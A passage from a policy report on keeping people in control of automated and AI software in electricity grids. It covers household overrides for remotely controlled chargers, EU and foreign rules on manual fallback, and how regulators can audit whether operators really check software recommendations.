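where $g$ allows for the fact that devices seldom all need full power together. It is 0.8 for two devices and falls as the number rises. A charger and a heat pump therefore share at least 7.56 kilowatts. If the household switches the heat pump off for two hours and gives all of this to the car, the car gets about 15.1 kilowatt-hours, or 84 kilometres. With separate limits the two devices would have 8.4 kilowatts in total, but the household couldn't move any of it. It can also add power from its own solar panels to the shared limit. All this requires a management system, so the choice is easier for households that can afford one.

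The guaranteed minimum also stops a network company from putting off new equipment indefinitely. The street transformer in the earlier example could carry 400 kilowatts, and its 100 homes used 150 kilowatts for everything except cars. The remaining 250 kilowatts can charge 59 cars at once at that minimum of 4.2 kilowatts each. If 60 households plug in together, turning the chargers down to the minimum is no longer enough, and the company needs a larger transformer or some other remedy.

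Stadtwerke Bamberg (2025), a municipal utility, describes remote control as a stopgap until it can expand the network, which is expensive and needs skilled workers who are hard to find. To keep this temporary, national rules require a company that expects to intervene again to look promptly for remedies. Since March 2025, companies have also had to publish their interventions on a joint website, according to BDEW, the German energy industry's association. The monthly figures give the number of devices, the average reduction and the total duration by postcode, so residents can see whether their area has a recurring problem.

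### Paying people for the inconvenience

Germany compensates households whose devices are controlled remotely with lower network charges. They can take a flat discount, which the regulator put at €110 to €190 a year in 2023, or 60% off the network charge per kilowatt-hour for a device with its own meter. The flat discount was worth 50% to 95% of the network charges for a typical electric car. Households with the flat discount can also choose charges that vary with the time of day, so they can have a price signal as well as remote control.

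Network companies had to offer the time-varying charge from April 2025, but some did not do so properly. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Rundschreiben 4 2026* (2026) says the regulator threatened two of them with penalties and gave them until 30 September 2026 to fix the deficiencies. Their customers had to accept remote control without getting everything they were due in return.

Network charges will change again from 2029, under a new tariff system on which Bundesnetzagentur (2026) began consulting in August 2026. In a plan published that May, Bundesnetzagentur (2026) said that dynamic charges would be optional for household consumers for the time being. This leaves the choice to households, although those that decline dynamic charges still have to accept the emergency reductions.

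### Choosing protections for a programme

An override and a guaranteed minimum protect people in different ways, and a programme can offer both. The other protections also have costs.

| Protection | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opting in | People agree before anyone controls their devices | Too few may join to relieve a local overload |
| Opting out | More devices take part, and people who object can leave | People who miss the letter take part without knowing it |
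| Advance notice | People can charge the car or cool the house early | Some emergencies give no time for it |
| Override | It covers needs that no rule foresaw | Many people may use it on the same afternoon |
| Limit on depth and duration | People know the worst that can happen | The company may need more help on a bad day |
| Guaranteed minimum | Basic use continues without anyone having to object | The company must build a network that can supply it |
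| Compensation | People get something for the inconvenience | Households short of money may feel they can't refuse |
| Medical exemption | It protects people for whom discomfort is dangerous | It fails if nobody knows about the need |
| Option without devices | More people can earn the rewards | Manual responses are slower and harder to predict |

Commitments to notify households often exclude emergencies. EnergyHub, an aggregator, tells thermostat customers that it will generally notify them of an event, but the utility may act without notice in an emergency. In Germany, the network company provides information during a normal reduction, and the household must arrange a way to receive it. This could be as simple as a message in the charging app, but a driver who doesn't get the message may find out only when she unplugs the car that it has less charge than she expected.

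The German rules exempt emergency services' chargers and heat pumps that serve critical infrastructure, but have no medical exemption for households. The need is smaller there because medical equipment plugged into an ordinary socket keeps its power, and the guaranteed minimum of 4.2 kilowatts should be enough for most home air conditioners. Xcel's Minnesota terms had neither a medical exemption nor a guaranteed minimum, so someone whose illness made heat dangerous could avoid a mandatory event only by staying out of the programme. A utility could instead exempt members who declare a medical need, without asking for a diagnosis. Some people might abuse this, but the utility would lose little demand response unless many did.

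People without suitable devices keep control of their homes but can miss out on the rewards. Xcel's Minnesota programme accepted only single-family homes with central air conditioning, which shut out people in apartment blocks. If a company recovers the cost of the rewards through everyone's bills, the people left out also help pay for them. A company with smart-meter data could text these people to ask them to use less electricity and pay them for doing so, and they would decide for themselves what to switch off.

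### Can the grid rely on people who may refuse?

In 2019 South Dakota's utilities regulator asked Xcel Energy why it should pay customers who could opt out. Xcel replied that the programme gave customers flexibility, and that it would track opt-outs and might remove people who abused them (*Data Request No. 1-22*, 2019). When the regulator then asked whether everyone could opt out at once, Xcel said it could call mandatory events if MISO, the regional system operator, required them (*Data Request No. 2-5*, 2019).

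The second question is the harder one, because scattered refusals average out. Suppose each household overrides with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $N$ households take part and each reduces its demand by the same amount, the typical variation in their combined response, as a share of the average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{N(1-p)}}$$

If each of 10,000 households has a 20% chance of overriding, about 8,000 will respond, and that number typically varies by only 0.5%, which a utility can plan around. With 50 households on one transformer, the variation is 7%, and a few extra refusals could cause an overload. Letting households override freely therefore suits national balancing better than protecting a single street, where a guaranteed minimum with no override makes more sense.

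Households don't decide independently on a very hot day, however. If half of them override because their homes are too warm, 10,000 households that each save 1 kilowatt provide 5 megawatts instead of 8. A utility that needs 8 megawatts on such a day could recruit 16,000 households. That costs more, but every household keeps its override. The utility needs to know the override rate on its hottest days, because an average that includes mild days would be too low.

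The same arithmetic helps in judging a lock-out like Xcel's. If each of its 22,000 thermostats saved 1 kilowatt, a 20% override rate would have reduced the savings by 4.4 megawatts, enough to supply 2,200 homes using 2 kilowatts each. A 50% rate would have reduced them by 11 megawatts, enough for 5,500 homes. These figures are assumed, but they show why the actual override rate matters. Locking 22,000 thermostats may be reasonable if it avoids cutting off 2,200 homes, but it is harder to justify if the utility could have bought the same few megawatts elsewhere.

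Existing programmes provide some evidence that demand response can be useful even when households can override it. Google and EnergyHub both let thermostat users override an event, and Xcel ran its Colorado programme for six years before it removed that option for an afternoon. This shows that utilities find such programmes worth paying for, but not how much response they lose to overrides in an emergency. Xcel's small membership in Colorado is also weak evidence about whether people accept remote control, since many customers may have lacked a suitable thermostat or never heard of the offer.

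Removing people who frequently override remote control makes the response more reliable, but it may exclude those with the greatest need, such as a family with a newborn. A company could allow a few overrides each season without penalty and reduce the payment after that. It could also offer a higher payment to households that agree in advance not to override in an emergency, and leave everyone else free to refuse.

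### Data protection and the European code

Since the AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't cover electricity supply, a household may have to turn to data-protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes about a person without human involvement. A company can still make such decisions when a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or another law allows them. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it.

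Slowing every charger on a street because the transformer is overloaded probably falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The decision concerns the equipment more than any individual, and a slower charge is rarely a significant effect. Article 22 is more likely to apply if an aggregator's software automatically expels a household for overriding too often and the household loses a large payment, or if software predicts that someone is out and turns off heating that the person needs for medical reasons. In the heating example, a review the following week would still come too late to warm the house, so the right to a review can't replace an override.

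The EU has also been preparing a network code on demand response, which would set common rules for aggregators and their customers taking part in electricity markets. ACER, the EU agency for cooperation among energy regulators, sent its proposal to the European Commission in March 2025, but the proposal is not binding by itself. Common rules could make it easier for households to find another aggregator, though a driver who needs her car tonight would still depend on what her charger allows.

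## Choosing rules that go beyond the AI Act

The demand response code is one of several EU electricity rules that could require safeguards the AI Act does not. Electricity rules apply to a company's equipment and staff whether or not its software counts as AI, so they can cover old automated controls as well as new ones. A regulator who wants to keep people in control should find out what these rules already require before asking for another law on AI.

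### What EU electricity law already requires

Two Commission regulations from 2017 set rules for how transmission companies run the grid and recover from a blackout. The System Operation Guideline, which is binding despite its name, requires each company to have a plan for losing the tools its control room depends on, to review the plan every year, and to train and certify its control-room operators. Under the Emergency and Restoration Code, companies must be able to keep critical tools working for at least 24 hours without their main power supply. They must also have a second control room in a different place, be able to move there within three hours, and test the move every year.

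The Emergency and Restoration Code also requires distribution companies and certain large grid users to follow the transmission company's emergency instructions without undue delay. This gives a control-room operator legal authority over equipment that her company doesn't own, which protects her discretion. The plan for lost tools comes close to a duty to maintain a manual fallback, but it only prepares a company for software that has stopped. An operator may also need to overrule software that is running but wrong, and a company with an excellent plan could still give her no way to do so.

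High-risk classification under the AI Act depends on a status provided by the 2022 directive on critical entities, which also imposes continuity duties. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies the directive covers. Each company has nine months from notification to assess its risks and ten months to start taking measures, including arranging alternative suppliers and ways to resume service. A company notified in August 2026 would have to comply by June 2027, about six months before the AI Act's duties on human oversight begin.

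NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies to most medium-sized and large energy companies, including aggregators and charge-point operators that no government has designated as critical. They must manage the risks from their suppliers, plan for backups and crises, and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A separate cybersecurity code for electricity, adopted in 2024, adds regular risk assessments and requires the companies whose failure would do the most damage to hold exercises every three years. These rules help keep attackers away from a human operator's controls, but they can also slow her down, as NATS found when it couldn't readily verify its engineer's login details.

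REMIT, the law against manipulation of wholesale energy markets, comes closest to regulating software that acts by itself. Since its revision in 2024, it has covered algorithmic trading, in which a program sets the price, timing or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Companies that trade this way must test and monitor their programs, limit what the programs can trade and plan for failures. They must also notify their national regulator and the EU agency ACER. But these duties protect the market, so an aggregator could comply with all of them and still ignore every driver who wanted to charge immediately.

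### What the 2021 paper proposed

Niet and colleagues wanted guidelines for the electricity sector that would limit automation and strengthen security. For example, flexibility assets would have to meet security standards before connecting to the grid. Niet and colleagues also wanted system operators to be able to depart from automated paths "even in fully automated systems". They didn't say what the limits on automation should be or who should set them.

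A general limit on automation could be dangerous, as the Iberian blackout showed. A better starting point is a rule that requires the ability to depart from an automated path. Such a rule doesn't set how much a company may automate, and it can cover even the fastest controls if people are able to change the settings in advance. But Niet and colleagues' version would give this ability only to system operators, so households would need a separate rule.

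As their other remedy, they suggested that ACER and the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network, through which national authorities enforce consumer law across borders, could together monitor AI in the electricity market. They wrote that these bodies lacked legal grounds to intervene. The remedy addressed their worries about dominant platforms and manipulated prices, not the loss of autonomy, so it would do little for an operator who couldn't overrule her software.

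The claim about legal grounds was also rather strong, since REMIT had banned market manipulation by any method since 2011. The 2024 revision gave ACER power to investigate cross-border cases, but neither version allows it to order an aggregator to restore a missing override. Consumer authorities may have a stronger legal basis, because EU law on unfair contract terms can apply if an aggregator reserves the right to change its service without a valid reason. However, they would usually act after a complaint, and on the contract, not the design of the charger.

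### A delegated act for grid software

In *Being Accountable is Smart*, Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) object to the condition in the AI Act's preamble that infrastructure must not depend on its safety components, because AI that controls voltage or frequency could then escape the strictest duties. They propose a delegated act that would set out a method for supervising critical AI services from planning onwards. The Commission adopts delegated acts to supplement or amend details of a law, using a power that the law gives it.

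The method depends on a measure of accountability. Volkova and colleagues surveyed 24 articles and found that 14 connected accountability with responsibility and nine with explainability. In their own definition, an accountable grid service meets three conditions:

- Its developers follow the sector's rules, and everyone involved has a clear role and clear responsibilities.
- Throughout its life, they trace how each step affects the output, record who decided what, and give the parties involved access to the data.
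- Someone monitors the service in operation, closely enough to see how design choices affect its output.

They left explainability out on purpose. Making a model simple enough for people to understand tends to make it perform worse, and they think that loss is unacceptable for some grid services. They accept a complicated model as long as developers keep track of its risks.

If a charging controller underestimated demand on a freezing evening, good records might reveal that a contractor had removed the coldest days from the training data as anomalies, a kind of data loss that Volkova and colleagues list as a risk. Investigators would then know the cause and who was responsible. But the control-room operator who faced the error would be no better off, because a service can meet the definition even if she can't understand or reject its output. The method would therefore strengthen public control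 more than operator discretion.

Volkova and colleagues call their definition quantifiable, but they don't yet calculate anything with it. They describe risks and safeguards for collecting data, preparing it and training the model. They leave the planning and operating stages, along with a worked case, to later research. A simple score could easily mislead a regulator. A developer who documented 19 of 20 steps would score 95%, even if the undocumented step was the one that removed the cold days.

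### Does the Commission have the power?

Volkova and colleagues name no legal basis for the delegated act, and the AI Act doesn't seem to provide one. Article 97, as adopted in 2024, lists the provisions under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. These let the Commission change, for example, the list of high-risk uses, the exception in Article 6(3), the contents of technical documentation and how providers prove compliance. None lets it write a method for supervising one sector's software throughout its life.

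The Commission could still achieve part of what they want by amending the list. Under Article 7, it can add a use in an area that Annex III already covers if the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights are at least as great as those of the uses already listed. It could add AI that controls voltage or frequency, and describe this use without the term "safety component". The human oversight duties would then apply.

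If the Commission put the new use under point 2 with the other infrastructure systems, households would still have no right to an explanation, because Article 86 excludes everything under that point. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could also block the change. They might well object, because as recently as July 2026 they excluded systems that serve only efficiency or automation.

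The Commission has a firmer legal basis in electricity law. The Electricity Regulation of 2019 allows it to adopt binding network codes on subjects such as operational security, training, demand response and emergency procedures. A code could require an override for any software that controls a large amount of demand, including software that isn't AI. The main drawback is that associations of network companies usually write the first draft, so the companies that a code will bind have a large say in it. Codes also take years to prepare.

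### The Commission's roadmap of June 2026

The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector*, published on 3 June 2026, sets out plans for the sector up to 2030. It contains seven flagship actions, mostly on data centres, smarter grids and data exchange. Human oversight appears in the sixth, which covers AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical devices.

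The Commission wants to set up a "European AI energy safety transformation group" that would draw on experience in the car industry and aviation. The group would work on transparency, explainability and human oversight, support exchanges about incidents, and monitor high-risk uses of AI in critical energy infrastructure. The Commission also promises guidance on high-risk systems and plans to work with national governments on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. It will ask its ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, for an opinion on how to govern AI in the energy system responsibly. The request mentions public trust, transparency and fairness but not autonomy, which the advisers could still raise themselves.

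None of this binds companies, because the roadmap is a policy communication and not legislation (Legal 500, *Data Centre Energy Efficiency*, 2026). The Commission doesn't specify who will sit on the safety group, what powers it will have or when it will start. It gives dates for only two parts of the sixth flagship action, a risk assessment of solar installations and a review of the rules on energy security, both in 2026. Distribution companies also seem to focus on these two measures. The DSO Entity's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy*, a summary by their EU association, describes both but mentions AI safety only in passing.

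The European Commission scaled back its plans for sharing incidents as it developed the roadmap. In 2025 it intended to create a repository of incidents and near misses involving AI, according to *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The leaked draft of the Commission's roadmap, also titled *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2025), offered a voluntary reporting system instead, and the final version offers only support for exchanges. This is a loss, because near misses are probably the best evidence about overrides. When an operator catches a bad recommendation in time, there is no blackout to investigate, and the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't apply. With a repository, a small distribution company could have learned from such a case at a company it had never dealt with.

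The dates also changed between the leaked draft and the final version. Agence Europe's *Tripartite agreements and a European energy data exchange centre* reports that the agency obtained a draft on 3 March 2026, six weeks before the planned launch. In that draft, the Commission promised sandboxes by the end of 2027 and the first AI models for grid management in 2028. In the final version, it expects the first operational models by the end of 2027 and gives no date for the sandboxes, so the models could be ready first. Developers may be able to use other test sites in the meantime. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes AI-EFFECT, which is linking laboratories in several countries so that developers can test energy AI under standard conditions. The request for an ethics opinion is also new in the final version.

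When the Commission writes in the roadmap about keeping control of AI, it mostly means European control over technology that might otherwise come from abroad. It has already restricted EU funding for projects whose inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, come from high-risk suppliers. Such restrictions could strengthen public control where a regulator has no power over a foreign firm. They would not help much with operator discretion, since a European supplier can also sell software that nobody in the control room can overrule.

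Most of the published follow-up between June and November 2026 concerned data centres and data. Legal 500 reports that the Commission proposed a sustainability rating for data centres on 21 September and opened a consultation on minimum standards for their performance. On 17 July it had proposed amending the Electricity Regulation. The Florence School of Regulation explains that the amendment would require network companies to set up a framework for sharing grid data voluntarily, partly so that developers can build and test AI. While negotiating the amendment, Parliament and the Council could add a duty on override or manual fallback, which might be quicker than waiting for a new network code.

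The review of energy security may have more direct consequences for public control. In September 2026, the Greek news report *Κομισιόν* (Reporter.gr) described draft proposals that would let the Commission declare an electricity alert for a region or the whole EU. After consulting national governments and the industry, the Commission could require countries to cut demand by an amount it sets. If this becomes law, a national regulator might have only days to decide which customers should use less. It could carry out that decision only if the companies that control chargers and heat pumps could change their software's priorities that quickly.

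### Rules in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates a broader category of AI than the EU's law. Its "high-impact" category covers AI in energy supply and other listed fields that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The software doesn't have to be a safety component, so a demand forecast or an optimiser could fall under the law more easily than in Europe. Companies must manage risks, protect users, keep records, arrange human supervision and explain results as far as technically feasible. But the Act doesn't define what a supervisor must be able to do, and the maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) is unlikely to deter a power company.

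Montana came close to passing a direct rule on manual fallback. As introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 212 would have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have needed a plan for running the facility without AI, and would have had to review and test that plan every year. Legislators removed these requirements before passing the bill as the Right to Compute Act, which mostly restricts the government's power to limit people's use of computing. The enacted version requires companies to write a reasonable risk-management policy, taking recognised standards into account, but they may do this after they have started using the system.

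The original bill also had weaknesses. It didn't state how much of the service had to continue or define a reasonable time, which could be an hour for planning repairs but well under a minute for voltage control. Still, it would have made companies test whether they could work without the software, which neither the AI Act nor Montana's final law requires.

American rules for nuclear power stations are much more specific. A station with one reactor in operation must normally have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on every shift. While the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. The rules also allow the company to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency, if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly do as well. A licensed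 senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure. This directly protects the operator's discretion to depart from written rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the equipment will accept her command.

Fixed staffing numbers also suit some designs better than others. The US nuclear regulator accepted different numbers for NuScale's design, in which operators run several small reactors from one control room, after the company tested crews in a simulator.

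The Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has written an AI convention. Article 7 requires countries that join to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to take effect. It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but gives governments more freedom in how they deal with other companies. A driver therefore couldn't normally rely on it against her aggregator. A government could use it to justify a law on overrides, and a court might consider it when interpreting one.

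Britain has not yet proposed rules. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) asked for evidence by 6 November 2026 on where the energy sector needs government action, standards or clearer regulation. In the United States, EPRI and more than 25 founding members, including utilities, technology companies and regulators, are writing the SAFERai.power framework, which will sort uses of AI into tiers and define levels of automation and guardrails. It could become a useful template for deciding how far to automate, but it is voluntary, so companies can ignore it.

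### Fixed limits or required results?

These differences reflect an old dispute about regulation. Prescriptive rules specify what a company must do, such as having four licensed people on shift, while outcome-based rules specify a result, such as being able to run without AI, and let the company choose the method.

Prescriptive rules are easy to check. An inspector can count the people in a control room, and a manager who needs to save money can't argue that the software has made one of them unnecessary. But a fixed rule can prevent a better solution. If the law had required a human to approve each time a shunt reactor was switched, Spain could not have replaced the slow manual control that failed it in 2025. A company can also obey a rule on staff or equipment without achieving the rule's purpose. NATS, for example, had trained staff at its manual terminals but far too little capacity.

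The industry also objects on grounds of cost. In July 2025, Eurelectric, the association of the European electricity industry, asked the Commission to limit the high-risk category to AI that directly affects safety components and to leave out supporting programs (Eurelectric, 2025). It argued that a broad reading would increase the compliance burden. Eurelectric's members have an interest in this argument because they would pay for compliance, but the point is fair for a small distribution company, which might keep a worse forecasting program to avoid the paperwork for a better one.

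Outcome-based rules avoid much of this. They can apply to any kind of software, and a company can choose the cheapest way to comply, whether that means more crews, a battery or simple timers in the chargers. They also fit Niet's later view that regulators should start from values instead of trying to contain a technology.

They are much harder to enforce when the failure is rare. Suppose the law requires a manual fallback to work at least 95% of the time. A fallback that worked exactly 95% of the time would pass $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $0.95^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no lower than required, a regulator needs enough successful tests to make that probability 5% or less:

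$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

That means 59 tests without a failure, which would take 59 years at one full exercise a year. The regulator therefore also has to look at indirect evidence, such as staffing, equipment and training, which are the things prescriptive rules specify.

A company can also get good results while losing the means to achieve them. It may pass this year's exercise with five engineers who will all retire within ten years. An annual test would reveal the problem only when the company failed, whereas a rule on recruiting and training replacements could prevent it.

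The law should require a result and add a few fixed minimums where a test would come too late. The Emergency and Restoration Code already works roughly like this. Transmission companies design their own restoration plans, but they must have a second control room and regularly test the move to it. For charging software, a law could require a distribution company to be able to supply essential customers for 24 hours without the software, and to hold an exercise every year. Beyond that, it could fix only the number of people who must be trained to do the work by hand.

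### Which rule for which gap

| What the AI Act leaves open | Rule, and whom it binds | What it requires | Status | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override of forecasts, optimisers and non-AI software | Network code, for system operators and large aggregators | A way to change or suspend decisions, or to set limits in advance where time is short | Possible under existing law, but would need a new or amended code | Slow, and network companies help to write it |
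| AI that keeps the grid running but may not be a safety component | Delegated act under Article 7, for providers and deployers | The AI Act's duties on human oversight | Possible under existing law | Parliament or the Council may object, and it sets no limit on automation |
| Practice without the software | System Operation Guideline, for transmission companies | Training and certification, to which the EU could add regular unaided tests | Law, except for the unaided tests | Costs staff time and does little for distribution companies |
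| Service after the software stops | Emergency and Restoration Code and critical-entities directive, mainly for transmission companies and designated critical entities | Continuity plans and, for transmission companies, a second control room | Law | Better suited to lost software than to wrong software |
| A household's own override | Rules for devices, such as Britain's for charge points, binding those who sell them | An override that works except where it would endanger health or safety | Law in Britain | Many people may use it at once |
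| Explanations and assessment of effects on rights | Amendment to Articles 27 and 86, for companies using high-risk AI | Reasons for repeated power cuts, and a check on who bears them | Needs new legislation | Governments have only just amended the Act, and companies will cite security |
| Learning from near misses | Incident repository, for companies that use AI in energy | Confidential reports that other companies can learn from | Planned in 2025 and then dropped | Companies may fear blame and report little |

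A national regulator doesn't have to wait for all of this, because it can often set conditions in the licences of network companies or in the terms on which customers connect to the grid, much as Germany's regulator did for remotely controlled devices. It should write these conditions for any software that controls equipment rather than for AI in particular. The AI Act is meant to keep the rules on AI the same across the EU, so a country that added its own requirements for AI systems could face a legal challenge.

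The regulator would also have to decide which aggregators to include. Suppose it requires those that control more than 50 megawatts to provide a suspension control that works without their servers. Fifty megawatts is about 7,100 chargers at 7 kilowatts each, so the rule would exempt small companies while covering those that could disturb a national grid. But an exempt aggregator could still overload a local transformer, so the regulator would also need a rule like Germany's, which lets the local network company limit chargers directly.

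## Auditing whether people are still in control

Most companies will report that they comply with whatever rules a regulator chooses and that people remain in charge. To check this, the regulator first has to know which software the companies use. American regulators were only starting to ask companies for this information in 2026.

### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. The order started an inquiry that had not yet produced findings or recommendations, though Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The utilities had 60 days to file their first inventories and must report every six months, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The commission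 will use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports the regulators' concern that hallucinations (plausible but false output), misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" could make critical infrastructure less safe and reliable. The regulators define AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition includes demand forecasts, though the EU's AI Act does not regulate most forecasts. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, and the commission will judge whether these are adequate.

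National Grid said it would provide the inventory and that it already had controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it used AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding faulty equipment early. Neither reply addressed whether staff could still do the work without the software.

In April 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the state had no inventory of the AI its agencies used, according to a statement reposted by Public Personnel Law (2025). Even a complete list would be progress. Government Technology reports that the audit covered four agencies, including the motor vehicles and prisons departments. It did not cover utilities.

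Arizona's regulator asked utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel then petitioned for a similar review in their state in October 2026. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want to know how much human oversight each system has and which outside suppliers are involved. The oversight question is a good one, but a utility could truthfully answer that an operator approves every recommendation without revealing whether she ever checks one.

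### Checking procedures against a framework

New York's commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". One of the few written for electricity is the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), published as a preprint in April 2026. It contains 111 controls (specific safeguards that an auditor can look for) in 11 areas of risk. Its first author, Suhail Ahmad Rana, says it covers AI for load forecasting, coordinating small devices, assessing possible failures and supporting operators' decisions. It therefore covers many systems that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk.

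The framework covers a system from design to recovery after a failure, and links its controls to five existing sets of standards and guidance. Three of these mainly concern cybersecurity, including NERC's mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (CIP). In May 2026 Rana published a second preprint that used the 111 controls to look for gaps in CIP. Given this emphasis on cybersecurity, AAIGF-E should be good at catching unapproved models, unrecorded updates and data that an attacker could change. It is less likely to reveal that operators have stopped thinking about the recommendations they approve, because a company can have all its documents in order while that happens.

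Rana mentions no trial at a utility in his account of the framework, and he offers consulting linked to it, so someone else should run the first trial. It should measure the staff time required as well as the problems found. If gathering evidence for one control takes half a day, auditing a single AI system would take about 55 working days, and a company with 20 systems would need roughly five people for a year. A small distribution company would have to audit only the most important controls.

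EPRI's SAFERai.power will include templates for both suppliers and utilities to document a system's risks, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Consolidated Edison and the New York Power Authority are among the founding members. If New York's commission adopted the result, it would be judging Consolidated Edison by a standard the company had helped to write.

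In Britain, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) calls for clear accountability and "effective oversight". Its *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) describes the goal as decisions that people lead and AI assists. An auditor cannot test either phrase until someone specifies what the people must be able to do. Ofgem seems aware of the problem. Its *AI assurance call for input* (2026) asked which tools for testing, monitoring and auditing AI work. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ofgem AI assurance call for input consultation response* replied that the sector had no shared idea of what good assurance looks like. Ofgem has also proposed good-practice guidance in its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*.

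### Who can stop the software, and who can change it

A regulator or company board that wants to know whether people are in control has to test people as well as read documents. The auditor should list the automated functions, trace who can change each of them, inspect the logs, test whether operators catch known errors, run an unannounced drill, interview staff and users, and return later to check what the company has fixed.

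The list should include relays and old control programs, because people can lose control of those too. It should also include software that staff use without permission, which the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors calls "shadow AI" and describes as a common challenge. An engineer who pastes outage plans into a public chatbot is unlikely to report it on an official form. The auditor is more likely to find out by checking network records or asking colleagues what they do when they are in a hurry.

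For each function, the auditor then needs names or job titles and a demonstration:

| Function | Who can stop or ignore it in time | Who can change its limits | What the auditor should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Operator on shift | Supplier or company analysts | A plan for tomorrow made without it |
| Advice on overloaded lines | Operator on shift | Company engineers | An operator relieving an overload unaided |
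| Charging controller | Aggregator's staff, and the driver for her own car | Aggregator's programmers | A stop ordered by the network company, and one from a driver's app |
| Relays that cut off customers | Nobody | Protection engineers, in an order set by a public authority | A changed setting that reaches the right relay |

An auditor can follow one change from start to finish. Suppose a regulator wants to lower the number of chargers the charging controller can pause at once in a district from 200 to 150. The auditor can ask the company to make that change on a test copy of the software and measure how long it takes. If the company has to wait six weeks for a programmer abroad, it has the right to change the limit but can't do so in time to respond to a cold spell.

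### Why the override rate misleads

The logs should show what the software recommended, how long the operator took to respond, what she did and whether the equipment carried out her command. If a proper check takes three minutes and most approvals arrive within ten seconds, the operators aren't checking much. An auditor should ask for the logs early, because the AI Act requires companies to keep those of high-risk systems for only six months, and half the year's records could be gone by the time of an annual audit.

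Companies can easily use these logs to calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject. This rate does not show whether the software is good or whether operators are alert.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Operators override five, and four of those five were wrong. Then

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{5}{1000} = 0.5\%, \qquad \text{share of errors caught} = \frac{4}{20} = 20\%.$$

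The operators let 16 wrong recommendations through. Their manager could still truthfully tell the board that operators agreed with the software 99.5% of the time and that 80% of their overrides were justified.

Two other control rooms show how little the rate means by itself. Each also receives 1,000 recommendations.

| Control room | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Override rate | Errors caught |
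|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as above | 20 | 5 | 0.5% | 4 (20%) |
| B, with better software and careful operators | 4 | 5 | 0.5% | 4 (100%) |
| C, where operators override at random | 20 | 50 | 5% | 1 on average (5%) |

A and B have the same override rate, but one catches every error and the other misses most. A regulator that set a minimum override rate would prefer C, the worst of the three.

To calculate the share of errors caught, the auditor needs to know which recommendations were wrong, including any that operators accepted. Engineers can replay old cases in a simulation and judge each recommendation using only what the operator could have known at the time. A small random sample isn't enough. In control room A, a random sample of 100 of the 995 accepted recommendations would miss all 16 errors about 18% of the time. It is better to review every recommendation that could have cut off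 customers or damaged equipment, and to sample the rest.

### Testing operators with planted errors

The auditor can avoid some of this work by writing the errors herself, since she then knows the right answers. Suppose she mixes 60 wrong recommendations with sound ones and the operators catch all 60. This is a very good result, but it doesn't prove that they never miss one. The formula for the yearly fallback tests, solved for the miss rate $m$ instead of the number of tests, gives its 95% upper bound:

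$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

Operators who caught all 60 planted errors could still miss almost one error in 20. If they had missed one of the 60, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 7.7%. To bring the bound below 1%, the auditor would need to plant 299 errors and the operators would need to catch them all.

The result also applies only to the group as a whole. If six operators each caught ten out of ten errors, the same formula gives an upper bound of 26% on any one operator's miss rate. This matters because the weakest operator may work a night shift alone.

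Realistic tests take time. At 20 errors per 1,000 recommendations, the auditor needs 3,000 recommendations to include 60 errors. At 40 an hour, that takes 75 hours in the simulator, or 7.5 hours for each of ten operators. She could plant an error in one recommendation in ten and finish in 15 hours, but the operators would soon notice and become more suspicious than they are at work. She should also count how many sound recommendations they reject, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

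Such tests belong in a simulator because an operator who misses a planted error on a live grid may carry out the faulty command. A company could block the command from reaching the equipment, but the block might fail. Even if it worked, the operator would be spending time on an invented problem while a real one might be developing. Operators might also stop trusting the software, as Bainbridge warned.

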